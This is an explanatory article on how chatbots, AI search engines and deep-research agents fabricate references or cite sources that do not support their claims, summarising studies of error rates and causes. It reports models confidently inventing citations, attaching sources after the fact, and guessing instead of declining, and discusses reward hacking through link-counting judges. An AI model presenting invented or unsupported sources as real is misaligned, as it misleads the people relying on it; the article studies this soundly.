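# Fabricated citations and misrepresented sources in AI-generated research summaries

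## What are fabricated citations and misrepresented sources?

A fabricated citation refers to a publication, court case or web page that never existed. A misrepresented source is real but does not contain the claim or quotation attributed to it. Human authors make both errors, and so do large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, when people ask them to summarize research. The references usually look so well formed that readers don't notice a problem until they look one up.

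*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists real harms from such errors, including *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York attorney filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Researchers often call these errors "hallucinations", a word that also covers false statements with no source attached. The narrower issue of citation support is whether a cited source backs the claim beside it.

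### How a citation can fail

Suppose a chatbot summarises research on naps for night-shift nurses, and one real paper on the subject is a 2019 trial by Marlow and Tennant, which found that nurses reacted faster after a twenty-minute nap. This whole example is invented, including the names.

| Failure | Invented example |
|---|---|
| A work that does not exist | The summary cites "Napping and Medication Error on Night Wards" by Harrow and Pell. Nobody ever wrote such a paper. |
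| A real work with wrong details | The summary cites Marlow and Tennant's trial under its true title but gives the wrong year, the wrong journal and a third author. |
| A dead or made-up web address | The summary links to a hospital's page about nap rooms, and the link returns an error. Either the hospital took the page down or no page ever stood there. |
| A real source that does not support the claim | The summary says that naps halve medication errors and cites Marlow and Tennant, who measured only reaction time. |
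| An invented quotation from a real source | The summary quotes Marlow and Tennant as writing "every ward needs a nap room". The sentence appears nowhere in their paper. |

The nonexistent paper and the made-up address are fabricated citations. The unsupported claim and the false quotation misrepresent a source. A real work cited with wrong details fits neither term well, because a patient reader can still find it, and researchers classify it differently. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels a reference fake if it has no matching record or if its title, authors, identifier, venue or year differs from the record by more than a small tolerance. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers, calls a reference "hallucinated" only if it contains verifiably false information and repeated manual searches find no publication. The same bibliography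 can therefore have many fake references under the first rule and almost no hallucinated ones under the second.

Different rules for counting citation errors can give very different results. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search for the bibliographic entries of 931 real papers. Only 50.9% of the entries had every field right, but the models had fabricated just 1.8% of the fields. Another 1.0% of the fields held real details from the wrong work or version, such as the name of a sibling journal from the same publisher, and 10.1% were missing.

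A dead link needs a further check because web pages disappear for ordinary reasons. Rao and colleagues look up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They class the address as stale if the archive has a copy and as hallucinated if it doesn't. The archive is incomplete, so some addresses classed as hallucinated may once have worked, though Rao and colleagues argue that their counts are too low overall.

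Whether a claim is true and whether its citation supports it are separate questions. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, one report stated that the UK competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Elsewhere, a correct statement that Synopsys was acquiring Ansys for $35 billion cited a link with no record in the Wayback Machine. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links and pages on the right topic can create false trust in citations that don't support the stated facts.

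### Citing from memory, from a search and from many searches

A model can write a reference without consulting a source. Training leaves traces of a huge body of text in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the model produces a reference from those traces just as it produces any other sentence. Writing is the only step in this process, so all five failures can occur there. Models cite famous works more accurately than obscure or new ones, and Rao and Callison-Burch found this pattern even when the models could search. The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited older papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

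An AI search engine is a chatbot that can search the web and answer with links to what it found. The model decides whether to search, writes the queries, receives a list of pages and composes the answer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined these steps in conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots and in a test with 1,000 fixed prompts. On the same prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched 140 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 825 times. When a model doesn't search, any reference it gives comes from memory and may be wrong or made up.

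AI tools that search the web are less likely to cite invented works, since most links in their answers come straight from the search results. Amani and colleagues found that at most about 5% of cited addresses came from anywhere else. Some links may still be dead, because the search index can return pages that no longer exist.

The larger opening is the writing step, where the model blends what it found with what it remembers. When Amani and colleagues split the answers into single claims, the link next to a claim supported it in 30 to 46% of cases. Some of the remaining claims matched a different link in the same answer, and some matched a page that the search had returned but the answer never cited. At least 15 to 20% matched no retrieved page at all. If the model sets a link behind one of those, the reader gets a misrepresented source. Wrong dates and false quotations can enter here as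 well, when the model rewords or completes what a page gave it. (To speak of one round of search is a simplification: the median answer used between two and four queries, depending on the chatbot.)

A deep-research agent searches and reads over many steps, then writes a long cited report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all sell one, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). The workings of commercial products are not public, so *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems. In all three, a searcher compresses web pages into snippets or summaries, a researcher turns those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Each role is a language model that works from another model's output, so distortions can carry from one step to the next.

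Errors can enter at every handover. A searcher can make up a claim that later stages then copy. An orchestrator can build on a note that never had citations, or drop some or all of the citations from a note that did. In one system, MS-Agent, the final report sometimes cited the system's own internal notes instead of web pages. Hirsch and colleagues also measured where errors arose in AI-Q, a system from the chip maker Nvidia. They found faults in 3.8% of the snippets taken from single pages and 70.8% of the researcher's notes. Even so, 84.7% of the errors in finished reports began with the orchestrator. These figures are based on 20 research questions, and another language model did the grading.

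A summary can still contain invented web addresses after all this searching. Rao and colleagues suspect that long synthesis blends the patterns of real addresses into plausible new ones, but they could not test this without access to the products' internals. Quotations may also be at risk, because an orchestrator that receives only notes has no original wording to copy.

### Citation recall and citation precision

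*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures of sourcing that recur throughout the research. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by the sources cited for them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim beside them. Under the paper's rules, almost every statement about the outside world needs a source, however obvious it seems. A source that supports only part of a claim counts towards precision only if the claim's sources fully support it together and none does so alone.

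The following answer, again an invention, makes five claims and cites six sources, A to F.

| Claim | What the cited sources contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nap before a night shift improves alertness. | A contains the claim. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Naps speed up reactions and lift mood. | B covers reactions only, C covers mood only. | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| The benefit lasts eight hours. | D gives two hours. | No | 0 of 1 |
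| Most hospitals now have nap rooms. | The answer cites nothing. | No | none |
| Nurses prefer naps of twenty minutes. | E contains the claim, F is about coffee. | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Three of the five claims have full support, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations count, so citation precision is 4/6, or about 67%. Liu and colleagues also combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is about 63% here.

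It is easy to score well on either precision or recall alone. If the answer kept its five claims and cited only source A, precision would be perfect but recall would fall to 20%. If it attached every page on the internet to every claim, recall would be high but precision would be very low. The scores also depend on how the grader treats missing pages. If source F were a made-up address and the grader skipped links that do not open, precision would rise from 67% to 80%, even though the answer had become worse. More generally, Rao and colleagues point out that tests of support overstate reliability if they assume the sources exist.

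Neither figure measures whether a report is useful or well written. DeepResearch Bench, a widely used test for deep-research agents, scores a report's quality separately from the accuracy of its citations. *Autonomous Research Agents* cautions that a report can score well on quality even when a reader cannot verify individual citations in it.

### Sources that match and sources the model used

A citation can support a claim and still mislead the reader about where the claim came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also point to a document that the system retrieved and that had a causal effect on the statement.

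Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Germany. Document 1 says that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. If a model takes the answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model gets the answer from its training and cites document 1 because it happens to agree, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though the printed answer is identical. If it cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect. They call attaching sources after the fact post-rationalisation. Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and then searching for supporting pages.

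Wallat and colleagues tested for this behaviour in a system that cites as it writes. They had Command R+, a Cohere model built to answer from documents, answer questions using Wikipedia passages. They then pasted a few words of its answer into another passage and asked again. The model cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. The 57% figure measures how often one model cited the doctored passage in one test condition. It has been repeated as the share of citations that are unfaithful, but the share in ordinary use may be far from 57%.

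Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and subtracted the cases in which the model would have cited the passage anyway. Their rates for relevant but uncited passages ranged from 2.9% to 14.8%, depending on the set of questions. In one run, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited a passage about Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary, even though the Ledger passage was still in its input. The effect therefore appears in two quite different models, but its size depends heavily on the model, the questions and the scoring.

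A reader can use a correct citation to verify a claim regardless of how the model produced the citation. But the process helps explain the failures, because a model that generates a claim first and then searches for a source will sometimes find none that fits.

### How developers train and grade models

A base model is a language model that developers have trained only to predict text and have not yet taught to behave as an assistant. It continues a document, including its references, in whatever way its training text makes likely. Papers use the term loosely. For example, Khan and Bhuyan call Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct their base model, although its developers had already trained it to follow instructions.

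Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. The score need not depend on citations. Khan and Bhuyan describe search agents whose training rewarded a correct final answer regardless of which passage it came from.

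An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. Judges make it practical to check thousands of citations, but they make mistakes. The judge that Hirsch and colleagues used agreed exactly with their human annotators on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy measure while doing worse on what it is meant to measure. If a judge gave higher marks to reports with more links but never opened them, training on those marks could teach a model to fill reports with links that don't support its claims.

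AI systems may cite badly because post-training optimises them for how a summary looks, but gaps in the models' knowledge, a tendency to guess, and simply following requests for references might explain the bad citations just as well.

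## How often do chatbots invent references from memory, and why would they?

A chatbot that doesn't search the web can only draw on its training when asked for references. In tests of such chatbots, the share of fabricated citations has ranged from under 15% to over 95%. The range is due partly to differences between models and partly to what researchers asked for and how they counted.

### Measured rates

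The best-known early figures come from Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. In April 2023 they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. Each prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. They then searched for all 636 references in article databases, library catalogues and publishers' websites, and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that did not exist.

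The fabrication rate also varied by type of publication. For journal articles, it was 73% with GPT-3.5 and 18% with GPT-4. For book chapters, it was 70% with both models, though the sample included only 33 chapters. Walters and Wilder also collected six earlier studies of ChatGPT, with rates from 17% to 94%. The 94% came from 18 references in geography, so small samples account for part of the variation.

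In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 13 models and 40 fields of computer science. Their prompt named a field and a representative paper and asked for 10, 20 or 30 related references. A program searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and marked the reference invalid if it found no close match. Of about 332,000 references in readable form, 50.3% were invalid. The researchers checked 400 of the invalid ones by hand and agreed with the program on 392.

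The headline range in *GhostCite*, 14.23% to 94.93%, pools runs with web search switched off and on. The runs without search are the better test of memory. These are the rates for six of the models:

| Model | Invalid references, search off | Invalid references, search on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 59.3% |
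| Grok 4 Fast | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | 95.3% | 94.6% |

Search may still be useful despite the results in the second column. Xu and colleagues turned on search and step-by-step reasoning together through a third-party service, and they caution that this may not have activated the vendors' full tools. All 13 models also date from December 2024 to September 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

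*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found a lower rate in medicine. It tested the default version of ChatGPT-5 on clinical guidelines from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and 195 of the 2,736 references (7.1%) were fabricated. Fewer than half of the references were correct in all seven details the researchers checked. An earlier study of a smaller model, ChatGPT-4o mini, found a rate of 7.9%, but the two studies used different prompts, guidelines and browsing conditions, so the drop may not reflect an improvement in the model.

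### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5's invented-reference rate is therefore about 7% in one study and 43% in another. The default product may have searched the web for some of its answers, which would lower the first figure. Rates also vary by subject. In *GhostCite*, the average across all models ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. DeepSeek, the most accurate model overall, ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a category for miscellaneous computer science. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 97.2% in digital libraries.

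Fame and age explain some of this. The real papers that came up most often in *GhostCite* were landmarks, such as the paper on U-Net, a widely cited image-analysis method. Of the references dated 2000, 27.6% were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. A model's training data can't include papers that appeared after the data ends, and it includes few mentions of papers that appeared shortly before. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a study by Niimi (2025) that found accuracy rises with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. In their own test of bibliographic entries, GPT-5 did not use search for 49 papers, 48 of them highly cited, and still got 85.1% of the fields right.

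The prompt also has a large influence. Xu and colleagues told each model to return exactly the number of references requested, with no empty list and no apologies. A model that could correctly cite only six suitable papers still had to return the full number. Since search, reasoning and list length had no consistent effect on the rates, they conclude that the errors reflect a basic limit of the models' bibliographic knowledge. But their design can't establish this, because every condition included the same instruction to fill the list, which may have caused some of the invented references.

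Walters and Wilder used a looser prompt, and 12 of GPT-3.5's 42 papers had fewer than the five references requested. Another of its papers carried a note that the entries were samples and "not meant to represent actual sources". The model seems to have produced a mock bibliography and labelled it as one. Without the note, a reader who had asked for a paper with real sources would have been misled.

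Rao and Callison-Burch found a fabrication rate of only 1.8%, partly because they gave the models the title and first author of a real paper and let them search for the rest, which left far less room for invention. The rate is also low because they counted fields rather than whole references, and a single reference has eight or nine fields.

Counting references with wrong details as faulty can double the error rate. In Walters and Wilder's study, 43% of GPT-3.5's references to real works and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, most often in a date, volume or page number. Adding these to the fabricated references raises the share of faulty ones from 55% to about 74% for GPT-3.5, and from 18% to about 38% for GPT-4. *GhostCite* leaves such errors out because its program compared only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors would count as valid.

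Small errors also add up over a whole reference. Rao and Callison-Burch scored 83.6% of fields as correct, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely right. With about 8.3 scored fields per entry, that share would have been even lower, about 23% (0.836^8.3), if errors were independent, but they cluster in certain entries. The scoring was also lenient about authors, requiring only the first author's surname to match. On that test, 90.7% of entries passed, but only 79.6% would have passed if every surname had to match.

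### Why a base model makes errors at all

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that base models make factual errors for statistical reasons and that the usual way of grading models then discourages them from admitting uncertainty. Their explanation does not involve any preference for impressive-looking answers.

The first half of the argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. It starts with a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random but plausible falsehoods. A language model assigns every statement a probability, so it can sort the set by accepting a statement as valid if its probability is greater than 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods.

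Now suppose that the model wrongly accepts 30% of the falsehoods. Each of these has a probability above the threshold, so together they make up more than 30% of what the model would write. Yet they account for a sorting error of only 15%, since falsehoods fill just half the pile. The rate of false output is therefore at least twice the sorting error from this source. A similar argument covers true statements that the model wrongly rejects, provided that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. In full, the result is:

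false output rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

The fraction compares the number of valid answers to a question with the number of plausible false ones, and is small when there are many false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training of a base model pushes δ towards zero, because if there were any gap, the model could easily be adjusted to fit the text better.

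Sorting true statements from false ones is hard when the facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday from their name, so it must have seen the date in training. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

The errors fall mainly on facts the model never saw, rather than on those it saw once, which it may well have memorised. But the facts seen once can be used to estimate how many were never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about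 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthday the model never saw. This assumes that questions about each person arise with the same relative frequency as statements about them in the text.

The exact theorem takes off some corrections:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 ÷ (number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability. With a billion birthday statements, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point, so a share of 20% gives a floor of about 19%. With a million statements, the sampling term alone is nearly 12 points, and the floor falls to about 8%.

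A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know". But a base model learns to imitate its training text, and people who mention a birthday in writing usually give the date. A model that never did so would be badly calibrated, and the resulting large δ would cancel the bound. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a similar bound for a setting without prompts or "I don't know" answers. They introduced the problem using references to nonexistent articles as an example.

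### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions. If it always guesses, it earns about 100 points and gives about 900 false answers. A model that answers "I don't know" each time earns nothing and ranks lower.

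If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so "I don't know" becomes the better answer. Even a penalty of one ninth of a point would cancel the advantage of guessing at 10% confidence. A penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t. The table gives the average score for a guess under four penalties, with "I don't know" always earning 0.

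| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with a false detail. The researchers doubt that another specialised test for false statements would help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. They propose penalising wrong answers on the main tests and stating in each question how confident a model should be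 before it answers.

### From birthdays to references

A reference combines a predictable form with details that are nearly arbitrary. For the invented 2019 trial of naps for nurses by Marlow and Tennant, a model that has seen millions of references can predict that the authors come first, that the title will mention night shifts and that the journal will probably be about sleep or nursing. The volume and page numbers follow no such pattern, so the model is unlikely to get them right unless its training text repeated them often enough.

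Observed errors fit this description. Walters and Wilder found that every reference followed APA style, apart from minor slips that were equally common in real and fabricated ones. Only 2% of the fabricated articles were attributed to a journal that didn't exist. Among GPT-4's references to real works, 3% had a wrong title, but 13% of the articles and chapters had a wrong volume, issue or page number. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, accuracy for authors fell from 97.3% on highly cited papers to 79.8% on recent ones, while accuracy for page numbers fell from 93.2% to 41.4%.

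Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible but incorrect title on machine learning. ChatGPT named the right university but got the date wrong by one year.

The way references vary from run to run also looks like guessing. Xu and colleagues repeated each request several times and measured how often titles recurred, with 0 meaning that every title was different and scores closer to 1 meaning more repetition. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invalid ones. A model tends to repeat a paper it has memorised, but when it invents a title, the title is usually new each time. A developer could therefore ask for the same reference several times and distrust one that keeps changing. Kalai and colleagues note that researchers have already used such inconsistencies to detect false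 statements. Lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain why a model presents an unstable reference as confidently as a stable one, which the argument about grading is meant to explain.

Models also do badly when researchers ask them whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues gave each of their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and the average accuracy was 38%. This seems to give only limited support to the link between recognising falsehoods and producing them. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so something other than ignorance must have lowered the score. The references came from published papers and probably included hard cases, such as real works with slightly wrong titles. Answering a question about validity is also different from the probability test in the theorem.

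### Objections to the account

Before Kalai and colleagues published their statistical theory, some researchers had blamed fabricated references on the fact that language models merely predict the next word. Walters and Wilder objected that one might then expect every reference to be wrong, but most of GPT-4's were real. The statistical theory accounts for both the real and the fabricated references, because prediction reproduces a reference correctly if the training text repeats it often and goes wrong if the reference appears rarely or never.

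Other works cite most notable publications many times, so the floor for facts that appear once gives no reason to expect errors about them. In *GhostCite* the models chose which papers to list and could have kept to well-known works, yet even among references dated 2000 more than a quarter were invalid. Missing knowledge explains why a model fails to complete an obscure reference correctly, but not why it starts one. If the models had run out of papers they knew, requests for 30 references should have produced a higher share of fakes than requests for 10, but Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference. The choice of a representative paper may have pushed models towards narrow topics, which would weaken this argument.

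The floor also applies only to calibrated base models, and people mostly use post-trained models. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and they reject the common claim that false statements are inevitable, because a system with a database of answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The theorem therefore can't predict how often a finished chatbot will invent references.

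For finished chatbots, the explanation depends mostly on the argument about grading, and the evidence for that argument is indirect. Kalai and colleagues tallied how ten benchmarks score answers, but they did not compare a model trained with penalties for wrong answers to one trained without them. None of the benchmarks mainly tests references, so a habit of guessing on exam questions would have to carry over to bibliographies. Post-training can also reduce false statements, as it did in several studies the paper cites.

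The incentive would be stronger if the grader never looked up the references. A reference with a 10% chance of being real might then earn credit nearly every time, as long as it looked right. Kalai and colleagues mention a version of this problem, in which language models used as graders sometimes accept wrong answers. Their explanation then starts to overlap with the claim that training rewards the appearance of good sourcing, and the two are difficult to tell apart from the finished references alone.

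A simpler possible explanation is that chatbots invent references to meet the user's request, such as a demand for ten references. In a small counterexample, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model guessed despite this instruction, but this is one question put to one model. A version of the *GhostCite* test that allowed short or empty lists would be much better evidence.

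The theory also simplifies what counts as an error. It divides answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", and treats a long answer as wrong if it contains a single falsehood. GPT-4's reviews in the study by Walters and Wilder had about ten references each. If each reference had an independent 18% chance of being fabricated, 86% of the reviews would contain at least one fake and count as errors, whether they had one fake or nine. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural here. A reference with the right title but the wrong page number is still useful, though it would be better if the model left out the page number.

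Web search gives a model less need to guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search doesn't settle the matter. Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that finding the right record removes many errors. In one experiment, a separate program fetched each paper's official record and the models revised their entries to match. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields they had previously got right. Failure to search can't explain most of the remaining gap between popular and recent papers in the original test, because the models had searched for more than 97% of the recent ones.

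## Do the sources cited by AI search engines say what they are cited for?

AI search engines often cite sources that do not support the claims attached to them. When a model can search, it invents fewer sources, and misrepresenting real ones becomes the main failure. Published error rates range from 17% to more than 60%, but the studies measured different things, and the products they tested have since changed.

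### What search fixes and what it leaves

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) used 202 questions to compare three commercial legal research tools with GPT-4, which answered from memory without access to search. The tools were Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Each uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it retrieves documents from its company's database and passes them to a language model. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false or misleading answers to slightly more than one question in six, and Westlaw to one in three.

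*What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article on LLRX, a website for legal researchers, reports a rate of 43% for GPT-4. Search may not account for the whole difference, because Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, but gave the commercial tools only the question.

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Magesh and colleagues accept that this was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real legal documents. But when they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case from a federal court in Virginia. A different judge had decided that case and other courts had hardly ever cited it, so a lawyer who checked only that it existed would have missed both errors.

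Some AI search tools still invented web addresses. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight tools in February 2025 and published the results the next month in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited fabricated or broken links. Grok 3 received 200 prompts, and 154 of its citations led to error pages. CJR does not separate invented addresses from dead ones, but all the articles in the test were easy to find on Google, so dead links probably explain few of the errors.

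### Sentences and citations in four early engines

Liu and colleagues tested four AI search engines in February and March 2023. They sent each engine 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay topics from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four paid annotators rated how useful each answer seemed, then checked it sentence by sentence against the pages it cited. On 250 answers that three people judged separately, any two of them agreed at least 82% of the time.

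On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The engines differed a great deal:

| Engine | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

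YouChat's recall was low because many of its sentences had no citation. Missing citations make an answer hard to verify, but they don't misrepresent a source. Precision is the better guide to misrepresented sources, and about a quarter of all citations failed to support the sentence they were attached to.

One answer claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. The NASA page it cited was real, reliable and on the right subject, but it reported instead that researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time.

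The engines whose answers seemed most useful had the least accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. This correlation appears to rest on only four data points, since the four pairs of averages in the table reproduce it, and it can't show whether the more useful answers from any one engine were also worse sourced. It also doesn't show that the annotators liked bad citations, because they rated usefulness before they checked the sources.

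Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. When an engine copies sentences from a page, the page usually supports them, but they may not answer the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use. An engine that copies less can write a more relevant answer, but it may add claims the sources don't contain.

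Recall also varied with the type of question, averaging 63.4% on Google queries with a short factual answer and 44.3% on the All Souls essay topics. Liu and colleagues think the engines wrote unsupported sentences when the search found no page that answered the question directly. Kalai and colleagues describe similar guessing in models without search, although here the engine could have reported that its search had failed.

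### News answers

The Tow Center tested eight AI search tools on identifying articles from excerpts, which is easier than writing an answer. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, copied an excerpt from each article, and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. They then graded all 1,600 responses by hand on whether the article, publisher and link were right.

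The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. Such an answer misrepresents a real publication by attributing to it words it never printed. But the test doesn't measure how often the tools' ordinary answers go beyond the pages they cite, because it didn't require the tools to support claims of their own.

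Some of the publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A tool might have been unable to find the right answer for these publishers' articles, and the researchers expected it to decline, but most tools rarely did. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, because they were less likely to decline and gave definite answers instead. These results fit the argument that models learn to guess rather than decline to answer, but the researchers ran each query only once and could not observe how the products worked internally.

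The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC examined full answers to questions about the news for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the separation of opinion from fact.

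They found at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of the answers, and a problem of some kind in 81%. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy. The sourcing category includes missing sources, vague or false statements about where information came from, and citations that don't support their claims, so the share of answers that misrepresented a source must differ somewhat from 31%.

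Gemini also raises the average. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini accounts for more than half of the answers with such problems, and without it the rate would be about 18%.

The EBU's accompanying *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) gives examples of errors in the answers. Gemini wrote that Donald Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to goods "including fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although the source it cited reported his death and the election of Leo XIV. ChatGPT may have relied on its training data instead of the page.

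Copilot made a different kind of mistake when it answered that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It reported its source correctly, but the source was a Canadian news article from 2023 and was out of date, since Sweden joined in 2024.

Two features of the study may have raised its error rates. The journalists were judging how products treat their own employers' work, and the EBU uses the results to argue for regulation. The journalists also began each question by asking for their broadcaster's own sources where possible. A French journalist asked Gemini, with a request for Radio France sources, whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. The answer relied on a satirical Radio France segment, misquoted it and linked to a video from *The Telegraph*. Without the request, Gemini might have used an ordinary news report. If so, this failure came partly from trying to follow an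 instruction that the search results could not satisfy.

### How a legal tool turned a company's promise into a ruling

The legal study by Magesh and colleagues shows most closely how search tools misrepresent sources, because the products it tested list the documents they retrieved. Of the 202 questions, 80 covered general law, 70 covered points that vary by court or change over time, 30 covered simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before testing the tools, so they could not pick ones that the tools were known to fail. Graders with legal training read every answer and its citations. Another grader rescored 48 of the answers and agreed with the first verdict 85.4% of the time.

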